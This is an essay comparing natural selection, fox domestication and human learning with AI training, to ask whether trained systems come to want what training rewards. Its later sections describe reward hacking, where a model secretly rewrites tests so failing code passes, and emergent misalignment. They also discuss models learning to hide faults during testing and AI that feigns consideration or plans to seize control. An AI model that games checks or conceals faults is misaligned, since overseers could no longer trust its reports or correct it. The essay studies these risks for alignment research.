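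A group in this record can also survive for hundreds of millions of years while nearly all its species die out, which is a weaker kind of survival than most people would want. Brachiopods count as survivors because some still exist, although most of the kinds that lived before the mass extinction do not. Humanity is one species, so its position is more like that of a single kind of brachiopod than that of brachiopods as a whole.

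## How far humans depart from what natural selection favoured

The second question about the rise of humans is whether the product of a process ends up wanting what the process rewarded. The evidence is in how people live, especially how many children they have. Some people cite contraception as evidence that humans have abandoned what evolution favoured, while others argue that a population of eight billion shows they haven't. Part of the dispute is about what humans are supposed to have departed from.

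### Whether evolution has a target

Helping relatives also counts towards inclusive fitness, so having no children is not in itself a departure from what natural selection favoured. Worker ants have no young, and *Inclusive fitness and kin selection* lists such animals among the puzzles the theory explains.

Hamilton's rule, *rb* > *c*, therefore gives a way to test whether having a small family spreads a person's genes. Suppose a woman who could have raised three children has one, so that *c* is 2. She spends the time and money she saves on her brothers and sisters, for whom *r* is one half. Her choice passes the test only if her help lets them raise more than four extra children between them. It fails if they have just the one or two children each that they would have had without her help.

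The rule predicts which genes will spread, but the organisms that carry those genes need not be trying to spread them. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, argues that a general drive to maximise fitness exists "neither in the design nor in the designer". A brain with only that drive could not choose what to do, just as a chess program whose only rule was "win" could not choose a move. Brains need more specific motives, such as a taste for sugar or a fear of heights. Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* takes its title from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who held that organisms carry out their inherited adaptations rather than pursue fitness.

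Those adaptations can go wrong without any modern medicine. Symons describes the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. About half the men and a third of the women smoked. Some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked for two hours and walked back, to earn a supply that lasted twelve hours. Heavy smokers had fewer possessions, and men with fewer possessions were less likely to have wives.

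Some critics go further and deny that fitness was ever the target. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) compares four definitions of fitness and argues that fitness under each can measure the intensity of selection. Kaj Sotala applies this to AI in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*. If a breeder keeps only the palest moths, pale moths have the highest fitness, but the breeder is selecting for paleness. In nature, selection can also start to disfavour a trait it once favoured. A bacterium that makes a toxin and its antidote does well among rivals without a defence. Once all the survivors have the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, and bacteria that stop making it do better. Sotala infers that an AI trained on one constant measure should be more likely to pursue that measure than humans are to pursue fitness.

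A critic replied under the essay that a single rule can cover changing conditions. Animals can evolve to grow long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat, and a long enough list of such rules would amount to maximising fitness. No animal follows the whole list because the brain required would use too many resources and make too many mistakes. Training may likewise produce whatever simple aim fits the training data. The reply only partly succeeds, since developers can hold a measure constant and nature cannot. But it preserves the basic comparison, which does not require the process to have a goal.

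Selection does have a direction in one mathematical sense. Suppose there are ten moths of each of two types, which leave three and four offspring each and breed true. The next generation has 30 of one type and 40 of the other, so average fitness rises from 3.5 to about 3.57. The rise equals the variance in fitness divided by the average:

Δ*w̄* = Var(*w*)/*w̄* = 0.25/3.5 ≈ 0.07

This is a simple case of the biologist R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. Grafen explains in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* that the theorem covers only the change that comes from shifting gene frequencies. Other changes can cancel this effect. For example, a gene whose carriers always raise 10% more young than their neighbours will spread even if it leaves less food for everybody as it becomes common, and the population shrinks and finally dies out. Selection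 within a species favours genes that increase their share of the gene pool, and a large population is at most a side effect.

### Small families, sperm banks and adoption

The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the global fertility rate at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself without migration. The UN counts 131 of 237 countries and areas below that level, and about 68% of the world's people live in them, according to Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people* (2026).

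The world may now be below replacement too. In a 2026 paper, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate this year's global fertility rate at no more than 2.19, compared with the UN's 2.23. They put the replacement level at 2.20, because death rates and the ratio of boys to girls vary between countries. They admit the difference is within measurement error, as Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports. Some countries are clearly below replacement, with 2025 rates of 1.51 in Mexico, 1.35 in Iran, 1.01 in Colombia and 0.87 in Thailand. At Thailand's rate, each generation is about 41% as large as the one before.

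Few of these people choose to have very large families, though most could have raised more children than they did. Symons notes that they know they could have, because they can see couples much like themselves, with ordinary incomes, who have very large families.

Contraception made having fewer children easier, but Sotala disputes that it caused the departure from what natural selection favoured. Long before contraception, people limited their families by neglecting or killing infants, and foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, have had smaller families than farmers. On his view, people still weigh children against other things much as they always did. He may be right about people's desires, but acting on them now has different consequences. When food was scarce, two well-fed children could leave more descendants than five hungry ones. Where nearly all children survive, parents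 of two will have as many grandchildren as parents of four only if their children have twice as many children each, and there is little reason to expect that.

Sperm banks offer a cleaner test of motive. A donor can have many genetic children for a few hours of his time, without raising them. A man who cared chiefly about spreading his genes would pay to donate, yet American sperm banks pay their donors. Most men could not have many children this way, since banks reject many applicants and few families need a donor, but if men had this motive, one would still expect them to compete for the chance.

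Hamilton's rule does not favour adopting an unrelated child if doing so reduces the adopter's own reproduction at all, because relatedness (*r*) is close to zero. Many adoptive parents cannot have children of their own and so give up little by adopting, which makes their cases weaker evidence of a departure from what selection favoured. Couples who adopt when they could have had another child are better evidence. They act on a strong desire to look after a child, which usually served fitness but does not when the child is adopted in place of their own.

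### Eight billion people

Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that all this overlooks the outcome. He measures a species' success by how many copies of its genes exist, and by that measure humans are more than ten thousand times as successful as a typical great ape. He adds that if intelligent creatures tended to lose interest in reproducing, we should find the ruins of earlier civilisations that died out this way, and we find none. Katja Grace likewise concludes in *Have we really forsaken natural selection* that humanity is plausibly doing "astonishingly well" by natural selection's standards. Tooby had made a milder argument to Symons, that people's behaviour since the invention of farming cannot have harmed their fitness too much, since their numbers have grown so greatly.

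People's motives also overlap with fitness much more than the example of contraception suggests. Parents give up sleep, money and sometimes their lives for their children. Sotala observes that most people still want children and plan for them. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that nobody needs to care about DNA as a molecule for their motives to match fitness. An animal could carry extra copies of its genome in every cell with almost no added burden, but selection does not favour this, because the copies produce no additional animals. Selection favours passing on traits, and a couple who hope their daughter will have her grandmother's laugh want something very close to that.

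The absence of ruins from earlier intelligent species is poor evidence, because it could equally mean that no earlier species became intelligent enough to face the problem. Humans are only one successful case, and their birth rates have been falling for only a few decades. Population size is also the wrong measure of success if selection favours a gene's share of the next generation. A commenter on Cannell's essay objects that people knowingly pass up chances to increase that share. Cannell replies that this is a quibble about definitions unless humans fail under some reasonable definition.

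Both views can be right, because one is about results and the other is about aims. Drives such as hunger, lust and love of children, combined with farming and medicine, have spread human genes very successfully, as a population of eight billion shows. But few men donate to sperm banks, which shows that hardly anyone was trying to spread their genes. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* puts human reproduction well above chance and well below the best we could do.

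Soares thinks that would not be good enough from an AI. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, he argues that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that ours include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Many couples who love children stop at two because they also want free evenings and a career. An AI that cared about people to that degree might look after some of them well and spend most of its resources on something else.

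### Whether selection will restore fertility

If low fertility is a departure from what natural selection favoured, it may correct itself. Any inherited trait that leads to larger families should become more common, because people with the trait leave more descendants. The trait might be a stronger wish for children or carelessness with contraception.

The speed depends on how much of the variation in family size children inherit. If the inherited share is *h*², average family size changes in each generation by:

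*h*² × variance/average

If people have an average of 1.5 children, with a variance of 1.5, and *h*² is 0.1, the average rises by 0.1 per generation and takes six generations, or about 180 years, to get back to 2.1. If *h*² is 0.02, it takes thirty generations, or about 900 years. These values are only illustrative, but a genetic rise of 0.1 per generation would be barely noticeable beside recent declines in fertility. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that fertility in the average country fell by about 0.062 births per woman each year between 1950 and 2023, or nearly 1.9 over a thirty-year generation.

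Selection could work faster through groups that pass on beliefs as well as genes. One of Cannell's commenters mentions the Amish. Suppose a group makes up 1% of a population and doubles each generation, while everyone else shrinks by 30%. If all its children stay, it becomes the majority in the fifth generation, after about 150 years. If half of them leave and adopt the outsiders' habits, the group stays the same size and never exceeds about a quarter of the population. Another commenter expects something like the second outcome, because no high-fertility community has proved immune to outside influence.

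In the meantime, the population will probably keep rising. The UN expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about nine billion around 2056. Extinction through low birth rates is therefore very distant, and selection has time to act. But a recovery in birth rates would mean that people with different desires had replaced today's population, not that people had come to want what selection favours.

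### Learning within a lifetime

Pope thinks AI training is more like the learning a person does between birth and adulthood than like natural selection, the comparison used so far.

He argues that natural selection and gradient descent adjust different things. Natural selection changes genes, and never adjusts a person's values directly. Genes set up a brain that can learn, along with circuits that make some experiences rewarding, such as sweetness, warmth or approval. The person's values then form as the brain learns from years of experience. Gradient descent changes the connections in the network itself, much as learning changes the connections in a brain.

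Next, Pope argues that someone who knew exactly how a child's brain learns, what it finds rewarding and what the child will experience could predict the adult's values without knowing how the brain evolved. The brain is also closer in size to a large AI model than the genome is. The human genome has about three billion letters, while a brain has something like a hundred trillion connections, and Pope expects systems with very many adjustable parts to learn in similar ways.

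Finally, Pope argues that human learning provides far more cases to study than human evolution. Humans evolved only once, under pressures that researchers can only partly reconstruct. Psychologists can observe people learning now, and there are billions of them, with different upbringings. Pope's rough estimate was that 60% of our evidence on how values relate to training should come from human learning and 4% from human evolution. He later shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning.

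| | Natural selection as training | Lifetime learning as training |
|---|---|---|
| What the process adjusts | Genes | Connections in a brain |
| What it rewards | Traits that leave more descendants | Experiences that set off inborn reward circuits |
| Product | The drives humans share | One person's values |
| Cases | One species | Billions of people |
| Example of a gap | Sperm banks without queues | Refusing a pleasure that would harm one's family |

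*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that natural selection is a poor model for AI training. Selection could only choose a general plan for a brain, and it failed to give every adult one abstract goal. That failure is like the failure of a developer who can choose a network's size and settings but not how it is trained, whereas AI companies control the training too.

The link between training and values looks much closer on Pope's model. A person who grew up loving dogs usually keeps loving them, and Pope doubts that the same person would eliminate dogs if given enormous power.

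Pope himself points out, though, that humans depart from the reward signal in their own brains as well as from fitness. Most people would refuse to press a button that would stimulate their reward circuits as strongly as possible but kill their sister. Their values grew out of rewarding experiences, but they care about their sister, not the reward. Similarly, some people avoid heroin because they expect to enjoy it too much.

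This gap is a problem for a developer who wants an AI to maximise its score, but less of a problem for one who uses the score only to teach the AI to care about something. The man who refuses the button has kept the attachment his upbringing gave him, in a situation his upbringing never included. But if he had been taught to love the wrong thing, he would be just as loyal to it, and a higher reward for giving it up might not change his mind.

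The billions of human cases are also weaker evidence than they seem, because everyone has roughly the same reward circuits. One commenter asked Pope to imagine a snake with human-level intelligence that went to school with human children. Pope agreed that it would probably learn to value very different things, because its reward circuits would be different. Human lives are therefore good evidence about how upbringing shapes values in a brain like ours, but much weaker evidence about a system with different rewards. Developers would need to know which rewards produce kindness, and they can't learn this from the success of human parents, who never had to design those rewards.

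A third mapping compares evolution to the whole field of AI research, which tries out designs and keeps those that work, and lifetime learning to a single training run. An AI's values could then differ both from what scores well in training and from what its makers wanted. Humans show both kinds of gap, but the human case is least informative about the second, which is the one that matters to the makers, because natural selection had no intentions.

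If training resembles natural selection, developers should expect a collection of drives that served the training target in familiar conditions, and should not count on the system adopting the target once it understands it. If training resembles growing up, they should expect values that stay close to what the system found rewarding, and fewer surprises in new surroundings. The second possibility is more encouraging, but nearly all the evidence for it comes from people with ordinary power over others. Absolute rulers come closest to testing Pope's claim about dogs and enormous power, but there have been few of them, and many treated their subjects badly.

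## Whether deliberate design and human training data change the result

Critics of the human precedent say that AI differs in two ways: developers know what they want, and they train their systems on human writing. Natural selection had no aim, and early humans had no text describing what it favoured. People have tested the first difference for thousands of years by breeding animals. The evidence on the second is much newer and comes from language models.

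Animal breeding falls between natural selection and engineering. A breeder has a purpose, but she cannot design an animal and has to choose among the ones she gets. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI systems are "grown, not crafted" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*), and the same is true of bred animals. If having a purpose were enough to make a process produce only what it rewards, breeders should get the traits they select for and little else.

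### How far selection moves a trait

Breeders can predict their progress with a short formula, the *breeder's equation*:

*R* = *h*²*S*

*S* is how far the chosen parents are above the average of their generation. *h*², the heritability, is the share of the variation in a trait that parents reliably pass on. *R* is how far the average moves in the next generation.

Suppose a fox breeder scores every fox for tameness and lets only the tamest one in six breed. If the scores follow a bell curve, these parents are about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. (A standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are, and about two thirds of the foxes score within one of the average.) With a heritability of 0.35, the average moves by:

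*R* = 0.35 × 1.5 ≈ 0.5

The rest of the parents' advantage disappears, because it came from things like a quiet cage or a good meal before the test. At this rate, even a breeder who knew nothing about genes could move the average by more than five standard deviations in ten generations, to a level that about one in 13 million of the original foxes would reach.

Selecting for one trait can also shift others. If a second trait is equally heritable, it moves by *R* multiplied by the *genetic correlation*, which measures how far the same genes affect both traits. At a correlation of 0.2, the second trait moves by about 0.1 standard deviations per generation, or one standard deviation in ten generations. This can make a rare feature much more common. If only the most extreme 1% of foxes have white patches at first, a shift of one standard deviation raises the share to about 9%, even though breeders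 did not select for patches.

These figures do not carry over to AI. Gradient descent calculates how each adjustable number in a network affects the error, so it doesn't waste two thirds of its effort as the fox breeder does. But those numbers also affect many kinds of behaviour at once, so a change that improves the score on one task can alter what the system does on another.

### The Siberian foxes

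In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Novosibirsk, Siberia. Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the experiment from the start and later ran it, describes its first forty years in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999).

Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Every month an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. At seven or eight months the foxes got a final score. In later years only about 4% or 5% of the males and 20% of the females were allowed to breed. The researchers did not train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that any change in behaviour would come from their genes.

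By the sixth generation some foxes were so friendly that the researchers added a new top category, the "domesticated elite". These foxes whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters before they were a month old. They made up 18% of the pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70% to 80% after 30 to 35 generations.

The researchers also bred a second line of foxes for aggression, and the two lines soon had no behaviour scores in common. To check that pups were not simply copying their mothers, the researchers gave tame pups to aggressive mothers and aggressive pups to tame ones, and even moved embryos between females. *Genetics of behavior in the silver fox* (Kukekova, Temnykh and colleagues, 2011) reports that the differences in behaviour were inherited. Selection worked equally well for tameness and for aggression, which is a reason to ask who is choosing as well as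 whether anyone is.

Progress was slower than the breeder's equation suggests. If tameness follows a bell curve of constant width, a rise in the elite share from 18% to 35% means the average moved by about half a standard deviation. The equation predicts that change in one generation, but it took ten. One likely reason is that the team kept bringing in foxes from commercial farms to prevent inbreeding, which would have diluted the tame line. Another is that selection uses up the variation it works on. The heritability figure of 0.35 is also approximate. It comes from Trut's estimate that about 35% of the variation in the foxes' defensive reactions was genetic, and some genetic effects depend on combinations of genes that break up when animals breed.

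Still, the fox experiment is good evidence that breeding for a purpose makes a difference. Natural selection had produced foxes that bite, but Belyaev wanted foxes that were friendly to people, and his team bred them within a human lifetime.

### What changed along with tameness

Many domestic animals have floppy ears, curly tails or patchy coats, a set of traits biologists call the *domestication syndrome*. Belyaev also thought that selecting for tameness alone might produce all of these traits.

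New coat colours appeared in the eighth to tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and curled tails. Later foxes had shorter legs, and some had jaws that didn't meet properly. Stress hormones in the blood fell to about half the normal level after 12 generations and had halved again by generations 28 to 30. The tame foxes matured a month earlier and averaged one more pup per litter. They could also follow human gestures as dogs do, although nobody had selected them for it.

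For sixty years the silver fox experiment was the standard example of selection for one trait producing many others. Dugatkin (2018), in *The silver fox domestication experiment*, says it began with "what amounted to a population of wild foxes" and that Belyaev's prediction was correct.

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, dispute both points. They traced Belyaev's foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where breeders had kept foxes since the 1880s and selected them for appearance and behaviour. A dealer sent 65 pairs to the Soviet Union in 1928. Photographs from the 1920s show a farmer holding a calm fox, and Canadian farm foxes already had white patches and occasionally floppy ears. Belyaev could not have created these traits by selecting for tameness if the foxes had them before he started.

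Lord and colleagues also looked at how common the traits were:

| Trait | Foxes bred for tameness | Unselected farm foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

The first two rows look like the side effect in the worked example, where 1% became 9%, but chance could also explain them. In a herd with the equivalent of 50 breeding animals, the frequency of a gene variant that starts at 10% drifts over twenty generations with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. It could easily double or vanish without any selection. A better test is whether the tamest foxes within the herd are also the ones with patches, and Lord and colleagues found no data showing this. They add that skull shape did not distinguish the tame foxes, although Trut had reported shorter, wider snouts.

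Trut disputes the criticism. She accepts that a few of the fur-farm foxes were not very fearful or aggressive, but puts them at less than 10%, according to Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*. Her 1999 article already said that the founding foxes were tamer than wild ones. In *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020), Wright and colleagues accept some of the points about the foxes' origins but argue that the test for what counts as a domestication trait was too strict. Lord, Larson and Karlsson reply in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that the only trait all domestic animals clearly share is tameness, which is part of the definition of a domestic animal.

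Lord and colleagues make the stronger argument about floppy ears. Their criticism weakens the evidence on hormones and development much less, and these are closely connected to fear. In a separate experiment, researchers bred red junglefowl for high or low fear of humans. *Effects of Divergent Selection for Fear of Humans on Behaviour* reports that the less fearful birds also grew larger and had a faster metabolism, but that their sociability, foraging and exploration changed relatively little. *The neural crest cell hypothesis* accepts that such experiments reveal real side effects and disputes only that they must all have one genetic cause.

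Directed selection therefore produces unintended effects, but most are modest and many are related to the target, which is somewhat reassuring for developers. Meat chickens are a less reassuring example, because breeders got exactly the fast growth they selected for and the birds suffered as a result.

### Why the starting stock matters

The foxes' Canadian history is more useful for thinking about AI than the argument about their ears. Selection worked quickly because some foxes were already tame. Even if they were fewer than 10% of the farm population, that was enough for a breeder who kept only the tamest few.

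Belyaev's team had much less success with river otters. Of 50 caught in the wild, only eight contributed to the next generation, and the project ended because so few bred in captivity. Rats bred for the same purpose, but from a population that had lived close to people, changed significantly within 13 generations.

Fur farmers also spent decades trying to breed foxes that would reproduce more than once a year, and failed. A few of the tame foxes mated out of season, but none of the resulting pups survived to adulthood. Strong selection for a trait is not enough if the population has hardly any useful variation in that trait.

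Human text may give AI developers good behavior to select from, much as fox breeders can start with the friendlier foxes. A model that has learned to predict human writing can already produce the words of a patient teacher, a loyal friend or a swindler. Later training can make some of these more likely without having to create kindness from nothing. This argument is stronger than the claim that AI will absorb human values simply by reading about them, because it explains why the reading matters even if the model does not yet care about anything. Its weakness is that the model has learned the swindler's behavior too, so later training could also make that more likely.

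### From human text to task rewards

While a language model is only learning to predict the next word of human text, its training does not specifically reward helpfulness. If the text so far is an angry letter, the best prediction is more angry text.

Next, developers show the model examples of good answers and use human judgements to improve it. People compare two answers to the same question, and a second network learns to give each answer a score. If the scores are *r*₁ and *r*₂, the chance that a person prefers the first answer is:

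1/(1 + e^(*r*₂ − *r*₁))

If one answer scores a point higher than another, about 73% of people would prefer it. The developers then train the model to write answers that score well. People still set the standard, but the model learns what they approve of, which is not always what is good for them.

A third kind of training scores the model on whether it completes a task. A program can check whether code runs or a sum is correct without human input. This lets developers train a model on problems that no human has solved, but the reward no longer reflects a human opinion about how the model solved them.

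Developers can keep a model close to its earlier behaviour by adding a penalty for moving away from it. In the ideal case, the trained model gives an answer *y* with a probability proportional to:

*π*₀(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*)

*π*₀ is the model's earlier probability of giving that answer, *r* is the reward, and *β* is the penalty's strength. The first factor reflects what the model learned from people, and the second reflects the reward and has more influence as *β* shrinks.

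Suppose a model cannot find the bug in a program. After learning from human text and feedback, it admits this 99% of the time, and 1% of the time it secretly rewrites the test so that the program passes. An automatic checker gives one point for a pass and nothing for an honest admission. The model ends up cheating about 3% of the time when *β* is 1, 60% of the time when it is 0.2, and almost always when it is 0.1. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing what the developers wanted.

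Reward can make even very rare behaviour common. A model that originally cheated once in a million attempts would cheat about 2% of the time at *β* = 0.1 and more than 99% of the time at 0.05. Real training does not follow the formula exactly, because a model has to happen to try the cheat before reward can reinforce it. But in the formula, human writing sets the starting odds and enough reward can overturn almost any odds above zero, so the argument from human data gets weaker as developers rely more on task rewards.

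Critics of the human precedent make a good point when they reply that the developers can fix the checker. If it also detects when a model has altered the test and deducts a point, more training makes cheating rarer. Natural selection never repaired a faulty measure in this way. But the developers have to discover the cheat first, and a more capable model can find cheats they would not think of.

### Narrow training with broad effects

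Experiments on language models suggest that developers cannot count on the effects of a faulty reward staying within the task. A model that learned to tamper with tests might still be honest about medicine, much as the less fearful junglefowl foraged and explored as usual, but it might also become less honest there.

Training a chatbot on examples of one bad habit, such as writing code with hidden security holes, can make it behave badly in answer to unrelated questions. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as broad but uneven, since a model may give terrible answers to some questions and ordinary ones to others.

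They first looked for a way to teach a model the narrow task without making it behave worse elsewhere. This might be possible because a network can often reach the same score with different parameter values. They varied the learning schedule for one narrow task, but found no strong case of a model that had learned the task as well and was better aligned in general. The search was limited, and other methods might succeed, but the result counts against the hope that the broad damage is an accident of one training schedule.

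When a network reads a question, it computes a long list of internal numbers called *activations*. Zhang and colleagues recorded these before the narrow training, both in the model that had only learned to predict text and in the version that had learned to follow instructions. From the activations alone, they could predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be after the narrow training. What a model learned earlier therefore seems to influence which of its answers the narrow training makes worse.

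This is evidence against a strong reading of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that an AI's preferences are practically impossible to predict. The evidence is modest because the researchers predicted scores on questions they could ask, for a kind of failure they already knew about. Someone who can predict which questions a model will answer badly cannot necessarily predict what a much more capable system will want.

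Zhang and colleagues also found that the narrow training had shifted activations in similar directions for the training questions and for unrelated ones. This resembles a genetic correlation, in which selection on one trait changes another because the same genes affect both. It would explain how a bad habit spreads, though similar shifts do not prove that one causes the other.

These things plausibly go together in a network because they go together in human writing. In stories and in life, a person who knowingly sells faulty brakes is more likely than average to lie about other things. A model that has learned this pattern and is then trained in one kind of dishonesty may become more like that sort of person in general. If so, human data makes both good and bad training generalize further, since a few examples of honesty or dishonesty could bring out the rest of the corresponding character.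 Natural selection offers no close parallel, because a taste for sugar, for example, does not make people more dishonest.

The two problems may also combine. If rewarding a model for tampering with tests teaches it that it is a cheat, a faulty checker in a coding exercise could affect how the model treats people. A developer would then need to worry about every reward, including those for tasks where cheating does no direct harm.

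### What incidents and tests can show

Developers no longer have to rely only on small experiments, because their most capable systems act for long periods with little supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills.

Suppose a developer tests its next model, finds that it does not reliably stay within its limits, and cancels the release. Both sides could cite that result. The developer could choose all of the training data and wanted a model that stayed within its limits, but did not get one. That would be hard to reconcile with the view that deliberate design and human data make alignment nearly automatic. But the developer also found the problem and withheld the model, as a fox breeder would refuse to breed from an animal that bit. Natural selection included no such check before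 humans began to affect the world.

People who agree on how accurate a test is can still disagree about whether to trust a model that passes it, because they began with different estimates of how likely a model is to be sound. Suppose a test catches nine out of ten unsound models and passes every sound one. If half of all models are sound, then out of 20 models the test passes ten sound ones and one unsound one, so a model that passes has a 9% chance of being unsound. If only one model in a hundred is sound, then out of 1,000 models the test passes ten sound ones and 99 unsound ones, and the chance rises to 91%.

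Repeating the test makes this problem worse if developers retrain the model each time it fails. Some of the retraining will remove the fault, but some will only teach the model to hide it during the test. A breeder who repeatedly tests foxes with an outstretched hand has the same problem in principle, except that the foxes don't know the hand is a test.

### Systems more capable than their makers

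Several tame foxes escaped from the farm, and all of them came back. They might have missed the people, but they might also have been hungry, since Trut thinks they probably could not have survived in the wild. We would have the same doubt about the motives of an AI that still depends on people.

No breeding experiment has removed that dependence. People have changed the temperament of foxes, dogs and cattle, but the animals have stayed under human control. Our ancestors' drives, by contrast, ended up in a world with far more options, and an AI that went from answering questions to running factories and laboratories would go through a similar change. It is sensible for developers to extend an AI's powers gradually and watch what happens, but an AI planning to seize control would have no reason to start while its powers were still limited.

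An AI's work can also be harder to judge than a fox's behaviour. A breeder can tell whether a fox has bitten her, but a person rating an AI's plan for a new drug or power grid may be able to tell only whether it looks good. If the AI knows much more than the rater, training may favour plans that look good over plans that are good. Developers can use other AI systems to help check the plans, but then they need a reason to trust those systems.

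Among the models a developer might produce, some may be really considerate and others may only act that way because it helps them score well. If both kinds score the same, rewarding the score doesn't change the ratio between them. Developers could change it by looking inside the networks, if they learned to recognise the difference there. Otherwise the ratio depends on what the models were like before this training, and learning from human writing might help a great deal at that stage. People describe ordinary kindness far more than lifelong pretence of it, so real consideration may be easier for a model that imitates them to learn. Nobody has yet measured the ratio, and heavy training on task rewards could change it in either direction.
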